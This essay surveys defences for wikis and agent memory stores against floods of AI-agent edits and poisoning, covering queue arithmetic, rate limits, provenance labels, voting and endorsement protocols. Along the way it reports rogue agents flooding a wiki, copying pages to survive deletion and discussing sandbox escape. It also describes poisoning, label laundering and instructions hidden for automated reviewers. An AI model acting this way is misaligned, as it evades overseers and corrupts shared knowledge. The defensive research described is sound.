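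In its blog post, the agent accepted that the block followed the rules but complained that its edits had been accurate and had cited sources. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. The agent's own claim of accuracy is weak evidence. Even if every edit was correct, volunteers still had to check them, and Jacobs had not asked whether they wanted that work. One editor also posted text designed to stop any agent running on Anthropic's Claude models, but it didn't work. The block on the account kept the agent out.

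On March 20, after the block, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule that prohibits using language models to write or rewrite article text. There are two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest copyedits to their own writing, provided they include no text the model generated, and they may use one to help with translation. The rule doesn't cover other language editions, whose volunteers set their own policies.

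The ban helps overloaded reviewers because they can reject machine-written text without checking every claim in it. But they first have to recognise the text as machine-written, which gets harder as models write better. The ban also applies regardless of accuracy, so it prohibits an accurate paragraph from a model but not a lie that a person types.

A company that wants its agents to maintain a knowledge base can't adopt this ban. Bot approval is more useful. Before an agent gets permission to write, its operator can say what the agent will change, how often, and who will answer for mistakes. The company can enforce this approval requirement in software because it controls who gets an account.

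### When edits arrive faster than reviews

A review queue grows whenever more edits arrive than reviewers can handle. If $\lambda$ edits arrive per day and reviewers can check $\mu$ per day, the backlog after $t$ days is

$$B(t)=B_0+(\lambda-\mu)\,t$$

where $B_0$ is the backlog at the start. The formula applies as long as there is a backlog. If $\lambda$ stays above $\mu$, the backlog has no upper limit, and a new edit waits longer each day.

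In June, about 13,000 edits arrived on DSEWiki in a week, or 1,857 a day. If reviewing one takes 30 seconds, which is enough to recognise spam, the week's edits would need 108 hours of work, or about 15 and a half hours a day. A moderator who spends half an hour each evening can review 60 edits, so the backlog would grow by nearly 1,800 a day. If edits had kept arriving at that rate for a year, the backlog would have reached about 656,000.

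The table shows what would happen after one such week if no more edits arrived.

| Review time per day | Edits reviewed per day | Backlog after the week | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 | 12,580 | 210 days |
| 2 hours | 240 | 11,320 | 47 days |
| 8 hours | 960 | 6,280 | 7 days |
| 16 hours | 1,920 | About 0 | – |

The real moderator finished sooner than the first row suggests, in about five weeks, partly because deleting a page removes all its edits at once. Agents were creating about 400 pages a day, so deleting the new ones at 30 seconds each would have taken a little over three hours a day. Deleting whole pages works when nearly everything new is unwanted, but on a wiki where agents also make useful edits, a reviewer has to judge each edit individually.

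Plausible facts take longer to check than spam. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each edit, which allows time to open a source, 13,000 edits would take 1,083 hours, or a week of full-time work for 27 people.

Having just enough reviewers isn't sufficient either, because edits arrive unevenly. The simplest standard queueing model assumes one reviewer who is always on duty, random arrivals and review times that vary widely. With both rates measured per hour, the average time from submission to the end of review is

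$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

At 30 seconds per edit, the reviewer can handle 120 edits an hour. The June average of 77 an hour would give a wait of 1.4 minutes. At 114 an hour the wait would be 10 minutes, and at 119 it would be an hour. A store therefore needs spare review capacity on normal days to keep delays short, and agents can use up that capacity overnight.

An attacker could also hide one false entry in a flood of harmless nonsense. If reviewers pick 60 of a day's 1,857 edits at random, they have about a 3% chance of seeing any particular one that day. Reviewers who start with the edits that could do the most harm would have a much better chance of finding the false entry, even with the same backlog.

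Small numbers of edits can escape moderation too. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives the example of a high school teacher's wiki about chemistry, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. Reviewing them all at 30 seconds each would take only 15 minutes, but the difficulty on a site like that is getting anyone to look. Automatically notifying the owner whenever a quiet wiki is edited would do more good than adding reviewers.

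### Rate limits

A rate limit keeps the review queue from growing by reducing how many edits enter it. If reviewers can check 60 edits a day, the operator can refuse any more that day from contributors who aren't yet trusted. In an emergency, the operator can set the limit to zero, making the store read-only while somebody cleans up. Doing this on DSEWiki would have caused almost no disruption because hardly anyone else was using the wiki.

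A posting limit has to cover more than a single account. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 names, or fewer than five posts per name on average. Unless a few names made most of the posts, a limit of five a day per account would have stopped very little. Using many names also defeats reputation systems that don't guard against Sybil attacks.

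A single limit shared by all newcomers avoids this problem, but a flood of edits can then shut out honest newcomers. If 1,857 agent edits compete for 60 places, an honest newcomer's edit has about a 3% chance of getting one. Limiting each network would have worked well on DSEWiki, where nearly all the edits came from Azure, but on a larger wiki it would also affect honest people and bots that use the same cloud service. Rate limits also can't stop a poisoner who needs only one edit.

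### Declared agent identity

Moderators can apply the other remedies more precisely if every edit names the agent and its operator. They can then set a limit for each operator, find all of an agent's work and ask the right person to stop the agent. Wikimedia made a similar request in a statement reported in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026). It wants AI companies to run their systems so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how they interact with a site.

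On an open wiki, agents choose whether to declare themselves, and those that cause trouble may be the ones that don't. Strict rules could discourage agents from declaring themselves if declared agents get blocked while undeclared ones go unnoticed. An attacker could also make a false declaration, such as naming an account "OpenAIResearcher" to direct suspicion at OpenAI. A name is therefore useful evidence only if the company can confirm it, for example with a cryptographic signature.

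Private stores can avoid most of this by issuing each agent a credential and refusing writes without one. This makes responsibility clear but doesn't make an agent's entries any more accurate.

### Bulk revert by author

Bulk revert undoes all of an author's edits with one command. It is useful when one account makes the same mistake many times, as with the 1,287 accidental errors on Wikidata. Someone who finds the first few errors can undo the rest without examining each one.

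Reverting all of an author's edits at once would have helped less on DSEWiki because there were so many names. At 30 seconds each, reverting the edits of 3,700 authors takes about 31 hours, compared with 142 hours for 17,000 separate edits. Grouping the edits by network address or repeated phrases would be faster still. It would also help with the backup pages, because an agent can use one name to copy a page created under another, and reverting only the original author's edits leaves the copy in place.

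The order of deletion matters if agents are still writing. Deleting pages alphabetically showed the agents which names would survive longest. A moderator who blocks new edits first, then deletes all the pages in one batch, gives them no time to react. Where that isn't possible, deleting in random order takes the same amount of work but doesn't reveal which pages will be deleted last.

The main risk of a bulk revert command is removing good work. An author who made one bad edit may have made 500 good ones, and other people may have built on them. If somebody hijacks an employee's account for an afternoon, reverting everything the employee ever wrote would do more damage than the attack. The command should therefore let the operator select a period, a task or a model version, and it should show a preview. It also needs its own undo function, because anyone who gains access to it can wipe out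 a colleague's contributions.

### Automated reviewers

The remaining option is to increase $\mu$ with software, which can run all night and handle thousands of edits an hour. Of the four remedies, only this one lets a store accept a large volume of agent edits and still check each one. It would probably have worked well against the June flood, where repeated names and phrases made the posts easy to recognise. The volunteers who searched for other affected sites used an AI agent to look for traces of this kind.

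However, software handles easy edits best. Suppose an automated reviewer deals with 90% of the 13,000 edits and passes the 1,300 difficult ones to people. If each takes five minutes to check against a source, people still need 108 hours, the same as for reviewing every edit at 30 seconds each. The software has improved the quality of the checks but has not reduced the staff's work.

An automated reviewer that runs on the same model as the writers may miss the same problems they do, and a hostile edit could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. The reviewer should therefore only be able to accept, reject or forward an edit, and people should regularly check a sample of the edits it accepts.

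In a company, the teams that benefit from an agent's writing can also provide people to review it. Wikimedia complained that AI companies leave reviewing to others. Suppose each team whose agents write to the shop's wiki has to provide an hour of review a day. At five minutes per entry, that covers 12 entries, and a team that wants to add more has to provide more time. Review capacity then grows with the number of edits, and one team's agents can't use up another team's review time.

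## Using an entry's source when agents retrieve it

Some false entries get past every reviewer, so the retrieval system also needs a way to decide how much to rely on each entry. One clue is the entry's provenance, which is the record of its origin, the channel it arrived through and anything done to it since. Ding and colleagues define provenance as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced a piece of stored state.

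### What a source label records

Many systems reduce this record to one label. Aegis, the open-source agent memory that Karunanidhi develops and has tested, labels text that a user types "internal" or higher, and text from tools, web pages and other agents "untrusted". A program can label its own entries lower than it is entitled to, but not higher.

The label identifies the channel an entry came through, regardless of whether the entry is true. If the shop's manager types "90 days" by mistake, the error is labeled internal, while a correct recall notice from a manufacturer's website is labeled untrusted. Because labels don't depend on truth, software can assign them without knowing which entries are true, but a label is only a hint about whether an entry is correct.

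Wikis keep more specific evidence than a label such as "web page", which covers both a courier's official site and an attacker's blog. A Wikipedia citation points to a document that a reader can open and compare with the sentence. WikiTrust used the revision history to work out who added each word, and that person's past edits are also recorded. This evidence doesn't establish truth either, since citations of retracted papers stayed up for years although anyone could have checked them. But it gives a reader who doubts a claim a place to start checking. An agent store can offer the same if it keeps a full edit record alongside the label.

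### What plain falsehoods did to one memory

Karunanidhi measured how much a source label helps against false-fact poisoning. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question among about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stored each exchange as an entry and retrieved 15 entries per question. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered from those entries, or declined if they didn't contain the answer. Its accuracy on 120 questions was 0.850.

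For each question, a smaller model then generated a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it, reusing the question's key words. It did this in one attempt, without checking how well the exchanges would rank. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the store and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. Utility retained, the share of the store's normal usefulness that survived, was therefore 35%.

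The false entries were a tiny part of the store, but they made up three of the 15 entries the model read. The system was therefore retrieving nearly all the false entries for each question, and one of them always ranked first.

The filter that rejected none of these entries was good at its intended job, detecting prompt injections. It caught 83.2% of those in a standard test set and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, while two other detectors flagged 42.8%. (The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but that is without the filter's last stage, a language model.) Of the 250 injections, 155 set off a component that looks for passwords and access keys, because the attackers' text, unlike a false playlist count, contained strings resembling them.

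Karunanidhi reports a "utility retained" metric because the attack success rate counts only cases where the agent gives the attacker's chosen answer. It misses cases where poison pushes out the evidence and the agent gives up or makes a different mistake.

### Adding the source to the ranking

Aegis adds a bonus for trusted sources when it ranks entries. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of an entry $m$ for a question $q$ is

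$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between question and entry, $\tau$ is a number for the label, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are weights. The value of $\tau$ is 0 for untrusted entries and 0.7 for internal ones. An internal entry with similarity $s_I$ therefore beats an untrusted one with similarity $s_U$ as long as

$$s_U-s_I<\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

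Aegis shipped with $w_t=0.15$ and $w_s=0.60$, so the bonus could offset a similarity gap of up to 0.175. The false entries were worded like the questions, and their similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than that of the genuine evidence. Accuracy was 0.317 with the bonus, statistically indistinguishable from 0.300 without it. Karunanidhi had chosen the weight by intuition and reports the result as a failure of Aegis's default.

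Changing the weights to $w_t=0.35$ and $w_s=0.45$ raised the offset to 0.544, more than the poison's advantage. Accuracy rose to 0.475, or 56% of the store's normal usefulness. A false entry ranked first for only 2% of questions, but false entries still filled about 1.3 of the 15 places on average. Presumably they ranked below entries that matched the question well but above those that matched it poorly.

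To see what the larger weight does, suppose a true internal entry has a similarity of 0.50 and a false untrusted one has 0.82.

| Weights | True internal entry | False untrusted entry | Highest score an untrusted entry can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.600 |
| Larger source weight | 0.470 | 0.369 | 0.450 |

With the larger weight, the true entry ranks higher. But its score of 0.470 is also higher than any untrusted entry could get, even with a perfect match to the question. Any internal entry with a similarity above about 0.46 will outrank every untrusted entry, whether or not it answers the question. If 15 such entries exist, the model receives no entries from outside.

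### When the true answer comes from outside

In that experiment, only the poison was labelled untrusted, so the label practically identified the false entries. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the store to remove this advantage. In one, 18.7% of the store was honest content labelled untrusted, so about 94% of untrusted entries were harmless. The other contained no poison, but the entries with the answers were labelled untrusted.

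| Store | Accuracy without source bonus | Accuracy with larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, plus harmless untrusted content | 0.3167 | 0.7000 |
| No poison, true evidence untrusted | 0.8583 | 0.0417 |

The bonus helped in the first store even though most of the entries labelled untrusted were harmless. But none of those harmless entries contained an answer, so hiding them also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore calls 0.7000 an upper bound.

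In the second store, the system retrieved no evidence for any of the 120 questions, and 96.2% of the model's answers were refusals. Real stores are less extreme, but by the same arithmetic, a system whose store gets 10% of its evidence from outside couldn't answer roughly 10% of the questions it otherwise could. For the shop, those might be questions about courier delays or product recalls. A developer could accidentally cause this loss by labelling a legitimate source too cautiously.

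Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in a formula of this kind. The experiments tried only two settings, with one embedding model and one answering model, so the conclusion relies on arithmetic for the weights in between. That arithmetic is fairly persuasive. A weight that stops this poison must offset a gap of at least 0.32, and an honest outside entry would then have to outscore loosely related internal entries by that much. Honest entries often won't, because they aren't written to match the question. An attacker who tuned the wording could also gain more than 0.32.

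### A cap on outside content

Karunanidhi instead proposes capping how many of the retrieved entries can be untrusted. An attacker couldn't get past the cap by writing entries that match the question more closely, and honest outside evidence could still be retrieved. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

The experiment suggests that the cap's size would matter a great deal. A cap of three places in 15 would have changed nothing, because the poison filled exactly three. A cap of one would have let in one false entry, but it would also allow only one honest outside entry, too little for a question that combines facts from several conversations. Within the cap, poison worded like the question would tend to outrank honest outside entries. A cap therefore keeps internal facts from being crowded out but does little to protect facts that come only from outside. The shop could set the cap at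 zero for questions about its own policies and much higher for questions about couriers.

*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also makes the decision depend on the question. For each combination of question and page, the system passes the page on, adds context about its source, excludes it or sends it for review. A vendor's page may have accurate specifications, for example, but the agent shouldn't present it as an independent comparison. The study did not test how these choices affect the final answers.

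Another option is to show the model each entry's source and let it judge the entry's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. An operator who only adds source names to the context can't rely on them to outweigh several copies of a false entry.

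### How a label gets laundered

Karunanidhi's results assume that every label is correct. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that attackers can often get a better label without breaking into anything, because agents rewrite and pass on what they read. Louck calls this laundering and identifies three routes:

- **Summaries.** An agent reads "returns: 90 days" on a hostile page and saves a note in its own words. The store now lists the agent as the source.
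- **Trusted tools.** A tool that the store trusts, such as a company search service, returns text that originally came from the attacker.
- **Staged corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the system takes the agreement as confirmation.

Judging an entry by its text fails here because the rewritten note looks harmless. Tracing which entry was derived from which also fails if the link disappears when the agent paraphrases. Louck calls a defence $D$ malleable if some laundering step $\ell$ can, without a trusted party agreeing, raise the authority $D$ gives to an item $x$, so that $D(\ell(x))>D(x)$.

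### Binding authority to origin

Louck proposes that the system fix an entry's authority when writing it. Software outside the model records the channel the entry came through. Entries from outside sources get no authority to trigger actions, the agent's own notes may only provide information, and entries from users or trusted tools may lead to actions. Anything derived from several inputs gets the authority of the least trusted one. A summary of a hostile page is therefore untrusted however respectable it sounds, as is a trusted tool's output if its input included untrusted text.

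An agent can act on an untrusted value if two independent trusted sources confirm it. Otherwise the user must approve that exact action, and the approval works only once. If the shop's agent is about to refund a customer because a stored note gives a 90-day refund period, the system would look for confirmation in, say, the signed policy and the till settings. If they didn't both confirm the period, it would ask a person to approve the refund.

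Louck checked the design with a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a small model with three entries and up to two sessions. Rules based on text or on derivation links allowed a forbidden action, while the origin rule allowed none in any of the 3,270 reachable states. Louck extended this result to stores of any size, relying partly on an argument worked out by hand.

Louck then tested five approaches on eight language models. The competing defences were Louck's own versions of each general approach, modelled on published research systems. The table gives the share of attempts in which the attacker's action went through.

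| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judge the text | 0% | 68% |
| Follow derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Control the current session, assume stored memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Bind authority to origin | 0% | 0% |

When the labels are right, the rule more or less guarantees the zeros in the last row. The more informative result is that the system still allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. In a separate test without the confirmation step, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The system also always asked the user before acting on unconfirmed outside information, which could mean many approval requests in a store that relies on such information.

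The guarantee assumes that the system identifies each channel correctly (for instance, by checking a tool's cryptographic credentials), that the attacker does not control the user's approvals, and that the confirming sources are independent. Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two trusted sources with a shared owner or data supplier. Requiring any two confirming sources let 67% of attacks through, but counting such related sources as one let none through. When the two compromised sources were independent, 67% of attacks still got through until Louck required a third source.

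The guarantee also covers only actions with consequences, such as payments or changed settings, so an agent could still tell a customer that she has 90 days. Louck leaves out memory shared between agents, where two problems would arise. One is that the design trusts what users type, but the attacker in the group-chat attacks described earlier was a user. A shared store would have to limit each user's authority to that user's own affairs.

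The other problem is that untrusted labels spread. If an agent summarises ten internal documents and one web page, the whole summary becomes untrusted. In a store written mostly by agents, much of the legitimate content could get that label, and a heavy ranking penalty would then hide it, as in Karunanidhi's second store. It seems better to keep such entries readable and use the label mainly to restrict what agents may do based on them.

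### Answering from each passage separately

Reader-side voting doesn't need labels. The model answers the question once from each retrieved passage, without seeing the others, and software combines the answers. One false passage can therefore spoil only one answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first defence of this kind with a mathematical guarantee.

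The guarantee is easiest to see in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and at most one is false. The other nine produce five votes for the right answer, two for a wrong one and two for "I don't know". The right answer leads by three, and the false passage can add only one vote, so it can't change the result whatever it contains. In general, the answer is safe if the number of false passages is smaller than its lead among the others.

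Free-text answers are harder to combine because two correct answers may use different words. For short answers, the software extracts keywords from each reply, counts each keyword at most once per reply, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords alone. For longer answers, the software adds up each possible next word's probability across the separate replies.

In one test on questions about recent news, an older model, Mistral 7B, read ten passages, one of them poisoned. Without the defence, its accuracy was 16% and it gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time. Keyword voting raised accuracy to 72% and cut the rate of the attacker's answer to 15%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that no single false passage could make the answer wrong. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed (71%, compared with 69%). The defence made answering take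 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, depending on the method and task.

The guarantee disappears once half the passages are false. Assuming that most passages are true may be reasonable for a web search on a well-covered subject. But a private store might have only one passage that gives the return period, and three false entries would then win the vote three to one because the other passages give no answer. Voting also works poorly when the answer has to combine facts from several passages, because the model reads each passage separately.

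Later methods combine the evidence in other ways. *PRA-RAG* (2026) computes an upper limit on how far poisoned passages can shift an answer's meaning. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that rank higher in the search results. It usually resisted poisoning better when the poison was ranked tenth rather than first. This is useful if attackers find it hard to reach the top of the results, but in Karunanidhi's test a false entry was at the top for every question.

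### Counting sources instead of passages

An attacker who can write one passage can usually write several, so counting passages as votes favors whoever writes the most. Removing passages with matching wording helps only if the attacker doesn't reword the copies. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model six false passages, two that supported the right answer, and two others. A filter that compared words caught every set of identical copies but none of the sets that a language model had reworded. A filter that compared meaning caught 86% of the reworded sets and wrongly flagged 1.8% of honest pairs of passages on the same topic.

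Rewording also made the passages more convincing. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the six passages were identical and to 22.8% when they were worded differently. Identical passages still did harm, because the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly and mostly refused to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

Plain copies can also sway models when nothing contradicts them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed language models false claims about invented people and asked whether they were true. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports credited to different outlets. Telling it that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report with no note, but when told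 that the three reports were reprints, it rejected all the claims, including the true ones.

The obvious fix is to group copies and count each group once. However, software that detects copies makes mistakes, and each copy it misses looks like a new source. Metales and colleagues' detector found 92% of lightly edited copies. If an attacker publishes one report and ten copies, the chance that at least one copy slips through is

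$$1-0.92^{10}\approx 0.57$$

In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent sources admitted 57% of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source.

Grouping worked better when a model still judged the evidence and was given one report per group. The researchers inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and added a second detector, which compares the names and numbers in two reports. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims, depending on the attack. With grouping, it accepted 9% of those spread by copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 percentage points. The second detector recognised only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked the same source, and neither detector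 can catch separate sources that coordinate to spread the same false claim.

An agent store can avoid some of this guesswork by recording each entry's origin when an agent writes it. Entries from the same web page then share an identifier, however often agents rewrite them. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) applies a stricter test, under which an entry gains credibility from another only if the two share no upstream source, model family or intermediary.

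Sources can also be partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for how many independent sources $k$ related ones are worth, if their errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Exact copies have a correlation of 1 and count as one source, however many there are. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reports with the same correlation never raises the total above two.

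Counting each source once can therefore discard evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models several reports from each of two sources. When reports from the same source had independent errors, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made their probability estimates worse. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent but better when the reports were exact copies. In a store that strangers can write to, losing some accuracy is probably acceptable, because counting every entry separately lets an attacker gain votes by writing more.

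Suppose the shop's agent retrieves eight passages about the deadline for returns. Five give it as 90 days, and three agents wrote them, all after reading the same hostile page. The other three passages give 30 days. They are the signed policy, a training manual copied from it and the till settings, each entered by a different employee.

| What the system counts | Votes for 90 days | Votes for 30 days |
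|---|---|---|
| Passages | 5 | 3 |
| Accounts that wrote them | 3 | 3 |
| Original sources | 1 | 2 |

Only the last count gives the right answer, and the attacker could reverse that result by putting the claim on two more websites. For facts that matter, the shop should count only sources it has named in advance. For its own return period, it doesn't need a vote, because the agent can look it up in the signed policy.

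## Endorsement of entries by many users and agents

The signed policy settles the shop's return period, but many entries in a store have no official document to confirm them. The best available evidence may then be that other people have checked the entry and found it correct. An endorsement is a logged decision by a user or agent that an exact piece of content may be trusted for a stated use. Unlike reputation, it applies to the entry rather than the author. Even if an author has written a thousand good entries, they don't count as endorsements of the next one, so an attacker gains little by hijacking a respected account.

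### Votes on exact files

File-sharing networks faced this problem twenty years ago. Gnutella, a network in which users downloaded files directly from each other's computers, was full of decoys, such as advertisements disguised as films. *Experience with an Object Reputation System for Peer-to-Peer Filesharing* (Walsh and Sirer, 2006) describes Credence, a program that let users vote on whether a file matched its description. Each vote included the voter's digital signature and the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If anyone altered the file, its hash changed and the old votes no longer applied.

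Credence used a voter's record only to weight their votes, based on how often the voter had agreed with the person now searching. Votes from people who always voted the opposite way from the searcher got a negative weight, which made even their false votes useful.

In a test with ordinary searches, Credence identified 246 of 328 decoys (75%). It missed the other 82 because nobody had voted on them. It caught every decoy offered by at least three computers, since widespread decoys annoyed enough people to attract votes. But of the 35,690 files with any votes, 33,530 had exactly one, so a rule requiring ten votes would have approved almost no files.

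### Hiding an entry until someone confirms it

PerMIT, the memory system by Jiang and colleagues, applies the same idea to agents. It starts by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. Everything from web pages, files and tools enters the memory as untrusted. When the agent searches that part of the memory, a second model with no tools reads it, and the agent receives only a handle, a placeholder such as "item 3". The agent can pass the handle on but can't read what it stands for.

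In the paper's example, a user asks her agent to email her dentist's phone number to her sister. The agent finds a handle and puts it in the body of the email. Before the email goes out, a gate shows her the exact text behind the handle, its source and her original request. If the text is a phone number, she accepts it, and the email tool receives exactly the text she saw. If it is a planted instruction to forward her files, she rejects it and the tool never runs.

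A language model can also take the place of the person at the gate. In tests with the delayed email attack described earlier, no attack succeeded on any of seven agent models when a language model checked the requests. Even when the gate accepted every request, only 0–10% of attacks succeeded on the four models tested that way, so much of the protection comes from hiding the text from the agent. But models checking their own agents' requests also rejected 3–14% of harmless ones, and two small models used as checkers rejected 5–34%.

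Jiang and colleagues proved that untrusted text can't reach a sensitive tool unless someone accepts it for that tool. A computer checked the single-user part of the proof. The proof doesn't cover whether the text is true. They write, "Trust denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness."

### Ten confirmations and one rejection

In the shared version, each decision at the gate also counts towards the entry's status for everyone. The system signs and logs the decision with the exact text and the intended use. Each identity can endorse a given text only once. When an entry has $N$ endorsements for one use, and a set waiting period has passed without a rejection, PerMIT promotes it to "community-confirmed". Other users' agents can then read it and use it for that purpose without asking.

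A single rejection freezes promotion and puts a warning on the entry. Users can still use the entry if they confirm it themselves, and their decisions form a panel. The panel consists of the first 31 eligible verdicts from people who need the entry and haven't judged it before. With the paper's settings, 20 acceptances clear the entry and 12 rejections remove it from the shared store. Since 20 and 12 add up to one more than 31, a full panel always reaches exactly one of these results. If too few people need the entry, the dispute eventually expires and the entry leaves the shared store without promotion.

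The freeze matters more than the number of endorsements. Suppose honest reviewers catch a poisoned entry 60% of the time, and an attacker needs seven of them to confirm it by mistake. If rejections had no effect, the attacker would get the seven confirmations after showing the entry to about 18 people. In simulations without a dispute process, poisoned entries were almost certain to be promoted once enough people had seen them.

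If reviewers accept a true entry 90% of the time, the chance of ten acceptances in a row is only 35%, so this protection would send about two-thirds of true entries to a panel. Assuming independent verdicts and one hostile panel member, the panel would wrongly remove only about one in 11,000 of these entries. But clearing an entry takes at least 20 more people who need it, and many small companies don't have that many.

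### The chance of promoting a poisoned entry

Jiang and colleagues calculate a ceiling on the chance that one attempt to promote a poisoned entry succeeds. With the same detection rate at the gate and on the panel, it is

$$P\le(1-q)^{N-f}+\sum_{h=m-s}^{k-s}\binom{k-s}{h}(1-q)^h q^{\,k-s-h}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that an honest reviewer catches the poison, $N$ is the number of endorsements needed, and $f$ is the number of identities the attacker controls. The panel gives $k$ verdicts, of which $m$ must be acceptances, and $s$ of the attacker's identities are eligible for the panel.

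The part before the plus sign, the gate term, covers promotion without any rejection. The attacker's own identities supply $f$ endorsements, so $N-f$ must come from honest reviewers. One catch would freeze the entry, so all of these reviewers have to miss the poison. With $N=10$, three attacker identities and a 60% detection rate, each honest reviewer has a 40% chance of missing it, and the chance that seven in a row do so is

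$$0.4^{7}\approx0.0016$$

or about one in 600.

The sum is the panel term, which covers promotion after a rejection. The attacker supplies $s$ acceptances, and the sum gives the chance that at least $m-s$ of the $k-s$ honest panel members also accept. If only one attacker identity qualifies for the panel, at least 19 of 30 honest members must accept the poison. At the same detection rate, the chance of that is 0.83%, and the upper bound for the whole process is 0.99%.

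Raising the quorum from 10 to 20 endorsements would shrink the gate term to about 0.00002%, but the ceiling would fall only to 0.83%. The panel term doesn't contain $N$, so a larger quorum can't bring the ceiling below that term. An attacker can choose the panel route by submitting an entry with one identity and rejecting it with another.

Only changes to the panel or better reviewers can lower that floor. Requiring 22 acceptances instead of 20 would cut the panel term to 0.09%, but it would also raise the chance of wrongly removing a disputed true entry from about 0.01% to 0.2%, if reviewers accept true entries 90% of the time. Reviewers' accuracy has a much larger effect, as the table shows for ten endorsements, three attacker identities and one hostile panel member.

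| Chance that a reviewer catches the poison | Gate term | Panel term | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 60% | 0.16% | 0.83% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 2.8% | 43% | 46% |
| 30% | 8% | 84% | 92% |

The relevant detection rate is also lower than the average, because the attacker can choose which reviewers see the entry. This means $q$ has to be the detection rate for the least careful group of reviewers the attacker can reach.

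### Five billion simulated attempts

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol in simulations covering five billion promotion attempts. With ten endorsements, two attacker identities and a 60% detection rate, the ceiling is 0.896%, slightly lower than in the example above because the attacker has one fewer identity. None of the nine attack strategies they tried exceeded the ceiling, including stopping as soon as someone rejected the entry and resubmitting it later.

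When up to 12 reviewers could see the entry, stopping early succeeded about 43 times as often as showing it to everyone at once, and exposed it to far fewer of them. A defender who sees many abandoned submissions should therefore suspect that someone is looking for careless reviewers.

In the simulations, sharing also reduced the number of approvals each user had to give by an average of 2.36, or 38%, in a community of 120 users with 122 shared entries. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and made the ceiling 58 times lower. Under the formula, the ceiling falls from about 61% to 1% if reviewers catch 40% of poison at the gate and 60% on the panel.

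The simulated reviewers made random decisions at rates the researchers had chosen. The results therefore support the rules for counting votes and handling disputes, but they provide no evidence that real people or models catch 60% of false entries.

### Communities of up to 90 agents

A second experiment used real language models. Communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents worked through simulated telecom support cases, wrote down what they had learned and reviewed each other's entries without human help. The experiment also included 12 entries containing injected instructions, and none became community-confirmed. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The test measured only whether entries became community-confirmed, so it doesn't show whether an individual agent accepted one of them for its own use.

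New agents then received the confirmed entries and tried each of 24 tasks twice. The communities hadn't seen these tasks. The table gives average completion scores, where 1 means that an agent completed everything. The last column combines all four community sizes, and the other scores are for communities of 90.

| Model | No shared knowledge | All entries, unfiltered | Confirmed entries only | Average gain from confirmed entries (95% interval) |
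|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.136 (0.065 to 0.209) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.112 (0.034 to 0.198) |
| GLM-5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.005 (−0.052 to 0.078) |

GLM-5 gained almost nothing, probably because it already completed nearly everything without help. The other two gained mostly on one kind of problem, faults with picture messages. In a banking version of the experiment, no model gained measurably. The agents could already look up what they needed in well-organised documents, so their notes added little.

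All three models scored higher with unfiltered entries than with confirmed ones. The filter kept 48 of Sonnet's 71 entries, and some of the 23 it withheld were evidently useful. The comparison involved no attack, so it doesn't measure how much harm the filter would prevent.

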